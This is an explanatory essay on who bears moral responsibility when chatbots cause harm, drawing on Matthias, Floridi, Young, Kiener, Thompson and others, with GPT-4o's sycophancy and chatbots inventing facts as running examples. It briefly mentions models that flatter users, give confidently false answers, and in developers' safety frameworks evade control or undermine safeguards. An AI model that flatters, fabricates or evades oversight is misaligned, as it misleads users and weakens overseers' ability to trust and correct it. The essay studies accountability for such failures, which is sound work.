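Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death but had no intent. "The chatbot hallucinated" is a similar explanation, and it sounds complete enough that people may stop looking for another. Air Canada went further when it argued that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot told people.

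Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in their software while using their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. A chatbot's developer may own the model, charge for it and refuse outside audits to protect trade secrets, while showing users a small notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms, which would make whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. This is reasonable when a customer loses money because a chatbot gave a false fare. Applying strict liability to every false sentence would be excessive, and deciding who pays would still leave open who is to blame.

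### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible. His conclusion in *The responsibility gap* rests on five premises:

1. Programmers lose control when they train neural networks instead of writing instructions line by line, because they can't read what a network has learned or check it for errors.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends increasingly on its surroundings, not on a fixed program.
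3. To adapt, it has to keep learning while people use it, so it will make mistakes while people use it.
4. Human experts often can't supervise it, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones couldn't do the work.

Matthias adds that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't sufficiently control. In one of his examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

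The first premise fits chatbots well, but the second and third fit less well because a chatbot's weights normally change only when the developer trains it. A thumbs-up from a user didn't immediately change GPT-4o. OpenAI's staff collected the ratings, decided how much they should count and approved the result. They could test the model between training and release, whereas Matthias's lift kept changing after its makers had finished with it.

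The fourth premise is true of single answers, since nobody can read every answer before a user does, but it isn't true of the model as a whole. The fifth is the weakest here, because people may need chatbots without needing one that supplies a dissertation title whenever they ask. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer. It can't avoid every error, so its designers made it report cancer when in doubt, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour. They couldn't control each diagnosis, but they did control which kind of mistake was more common. A chatbot's developer can make a similar choice between invented titles and unnecessary "I don't know" answers.

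### What developers could have foreseen

The argument also depends on makers being unable to predict what their machines will do, which became less true every year for confident errors and sycophancy. Price and Stone published experiments on overconfident advisers in 2004, though nobody could expect a programmer at the time to apply them to chatbots. Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Hosking's and Sharma's groups published studies of raters in 2023, and Leng's group published a study of reward models in 2024.

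The people who built the first ChatGPT could therefore say that little evidence of sycophancy in chatbots was available to them, but whoever approved the GPT-4o update in April 2025 could not. Publication dates show only what a diligent developer could have known, but OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk. A small business that put the model on its website would have a better excuse for not following the research.

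Matthias anticipates a reply like this in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee against errors, and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that no one can tell from the figure which passenger will be left waiting. But we blame a cook who leaves fish out overnight even though he doesn't know which diner will fall ill. Thompson's standard is more sensible, since he thinks an executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

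For example, suppose tests show that a chatbot invents a title for 20% of obscure dissertations. If users ask about 50 of them and the errors are independent, the chance that it invents no titles is $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000. The developer can be almost certain that someone will get a false title, even though it can't predict who.

Some tendencies are hard to foresee. An engineer who penalised long answers before anyone had shown that this could make a model overconfident may have caused many false answers through no fault of her own. Matthias's argument applies much better to her than to the managers of 2025. He doesn't seem to want to excuse large companies, either. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

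### Too few responsible people, or too many

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to Matthias by whether they deny that there are gaps, accept them without much concern, or find them worrying. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies them, treating moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. Peter Königs instead asks what would be so bad about a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

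How troubling a responsibility gap is depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's duties to prevent harm). With the length penalty, there may be nobody to blame, but the engineer can still explain what she did, and the company can explain itself to a regulator and retrain the model. A gap in culpability alone isn't very troubling if people still meet their other responsibilities.

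In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks the difficulty with harm caused by AI is that too many people are responsible, not too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. Kiener thinks he owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and it wasn't enough. In general, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it. Kiener thinks many of the people who develop and use an AI system that causes harm meet both conditions.

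This argument is persuasive as long as "answering" means explaining. It doesn't show that any of these people deserves blame, and Kiener leaves that question open until they have answered.

### Sharing responsibility by cause or by power

Luciano Floridi proposed something similar in 2016 under the name "faultless responsibility". When harmless acts in a network of people and programs combine to cause harm, he would by default hold every agent that contributed fully responsible, whatever it intended. The idea borrows from strict liability and from the way engineers train neural networks, in which a program sends the error in an output back through the connections that produced it. If everyone knows in advance that they will share responsibility, they all have a reason to improve their own part.

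The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model to address the problem of clothes made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt isn't to blame for conditions in the factory, but she takes part in the system that produces them, so she shares a duty to help change it. What she should do depends on her power over the system, the privileges she gets from it, her interest in changing it, and her ability to act with others.

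The table applies both views to a false dissertation title that a badly chosen reward made more likely.

| Contributor | Faultless responsibility | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Responsible if their choices contributed, even if the rules forbade looking titles up | Have little power alone, but can press together for more time and a "can't tell" button |
| Staff who set the objective | Responsible, even if they ran sensible tests | Have the most power, so should change the reward and measure the effect |
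| Benchmark authors | Responsible only if their test influenced the model | Can agree to penalise wrong answers, whether or not this developer used their tests |
| Deployers | Responsible for the title if their own chatbot gave it | Profit from chatbots and choose suppliers, so can jointly demand error rates |

In Floridi's view, the rater and the engineer are equally responsible once both have contributed, while in Young's, the engineer is expected to do much more. In Young's view, responsibility also extends to those who had nothing to do with this invented title, such as a business whose own chatbot has never invented one.

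Floridi's approach, which calls a rater fully responsible, is a good way to start an investigation. If the rater is asked to explain herself, she can say that she had three minutes and that the rules forbade looking anything up, which leads to whoever wrote the rules. But the approach is a poor way to hand out penalties, because it would be unjust to fine or dismiss her for a title she wasn't allowed to check.

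Young's approach is better for deciding who should do what next. Germani and Spitale (2026) take a similar view of chatbots in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*. They argue that developers, institutions, users and societies have different responsibilities because they have different kinds of influence. In their view, responsibility extends to users who ask a chatbot to "demonstrate" a conclusion they have already chosen and then present the result as objective.

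It is hard to keep these duties separate from blame for long, though Young preferred to. In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who has a duty and doesn't carry it out becomes guilty of neglecting it. A benchmark author who learns in 2026 that her scoring rule encourages guessing isn't to blame for having used it, but she would be to blame if she published new tests with the same rule in 2030 without a good reason.

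### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

A person's moral responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it, though critics of shared responsibility often say that if everyone is responsible, no one is. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If two assassins shoot the same victim, the second doesn't make the first less guilty.

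The objection is much stronger as a prediction about what people will do. Thompson himself warns that when everyone is responsible, probably nobody will act. Kiener describes the same difficulty as a dilemma in which a user can't question hundreds of raters and engineers, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener suggests that people with a higher degree of responsibility could be the first to answer. Someone can also volunteer to answer, which lets others question her without treating her unfairly. OpenAI did this as a company after the GPT-4o update. Volunteering works less well inside a company, where a manager might persuade a junior employee to volunteer.

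Thompson proposes that an organisation study past failures and then give specific people the job of overseeing how it works and correcting defects, or recommending corrections, before anything goes wrong. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame, even for a disaster that many people caused. Thompson concedes that this adds more people, but their duties are clearer. In the airline case, the contract could name one person at either firm who must check answers about fares.

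The overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, but Thompson points out that these requirements can conflict, since the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. They also have to be willing to name the individuals responsible. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals, which he thinks made its report a worse guide for later officials. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has the same weakness because it names nobody. An overseer who read it would know to add a sycophancy test, but not whether the managers had lacked information or ignored it.

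### When blame lands in the wrong place

When no one has been named as responsible, blame tends to fall on the most visible person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

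Raters could easily become crumple zones, and so could users. "Human feedback made the chatbot sycophantic" sounds like a criticism of the raters, even if a manager told them to put helpfulness first. Cooper and colleagues describe companies that blame people for misusing a product when its design was unclear or misleading, and they mention accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. But some users do deserve part of the blame, such as a lawyer who cites an invented case in court when she had time to look it up.

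Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that the model itself now "absorbs the blame" and protects the people behind it, at least in corporate and legal explanations of failures. Developers' safety frameworks describe models that evade control or undermine safeguards, as if the model were the only source of its failures. Singhal compares a model to a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers long after the engineer who wanted them to slow down has gone home. A model similarly carries the judgements of the people who wrote its training text, ranked its answers, drafted its principles and set its safety thresholds.

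Singhal's evidence comes from reading documents, not from measuring whom people blame, and Singhal acknowledges that those documents also give developers duties. Singhal also accepts that training can produce behaviour that no contributor anticipated, so the paper goes too far in describing a model's failure as a failure of human judgement. It is more convincing about the consequences. A company that decides "the model hallucinated" will probably adjust the model and leave the rater instructions and release deadlines unchanged.

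In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they think companies shouldn't dismiss people who blame one. They treat such blame as evidence and sort it into three kinds. People who say they don't know how the system works may be pointing to poor disclosure. People who say it overruled them may be pointing to an institution that gave it too much authority. People who call its behaviour unacceptable may have noticed that it broke a widely shared rule.

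A user who complains that a chatbot "just made it up" may never have learned that it answers even when it is guessing. This reading is sensible, but Killoran and Park haven't tested whether it identifies the right people. The same complaint could also come from a fault in the training reward, which users can't see.

### Making contributions traceable

Better records would settle some of these disputes. In the invented example below, a developer has kept a copy of its model from each stage of training. After a complaint, staff ask every copy for the titles of the same 100 obscure dissertations.

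| Saved copy | Invented titles | What the records for that stage contain |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 35 | Sources of the text and how staff filtered it |
| After example answers | 50 | Who wrote the answers, and under what guidelines |
| After the first reward | 52 | Rater instructions and tests of the reward model |
| After a change to the reward | 81 | Old and new weights, who approved the change and why |

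The biggest jump follows the change to the reward, so the developer should start with whoever approved it. Others may also be at fault, because earlier training affects how much a given reward adds. To check, staff could train the third copy again with the old weights and see whether the jump disappears.

Publishing rater instructions would let outsiders tell whether a rater made a mistake or followed the instructions, without revealing anyone's name. OpenAI made this possible in its InstructGPT paper by disclosing the rule that put helpfulness above truthfulness.

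Companies are less likely to publish their reward weights, because competitors could copy them, but they can record the weights and show them to an outsider. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at every stage of development instead of just one at the end. Singhal wants incident reports to identify who made the decisions, and would let developers keep secrets only if they accept the burden of proving that their model didn't cause a reported harm. That burden would give developers a strong reason to keep records, though they could find some false reports almost impossible to disprove.

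Outsiders have recently gained more access to AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given access much like an employee's to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

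These arrangements partly meet Thompson's two requirements. Assessors who work inside a company can learn things that no outside test would reveal, but they depend on the company for access. The scope of their work matters as much as their freedom to publish. An assessor looking for sabotage may never open the rater instructions, so an agreement meant to help trace confident errors should list those instructions, the reward weights and the record of who approved each release among the materials to be examined.
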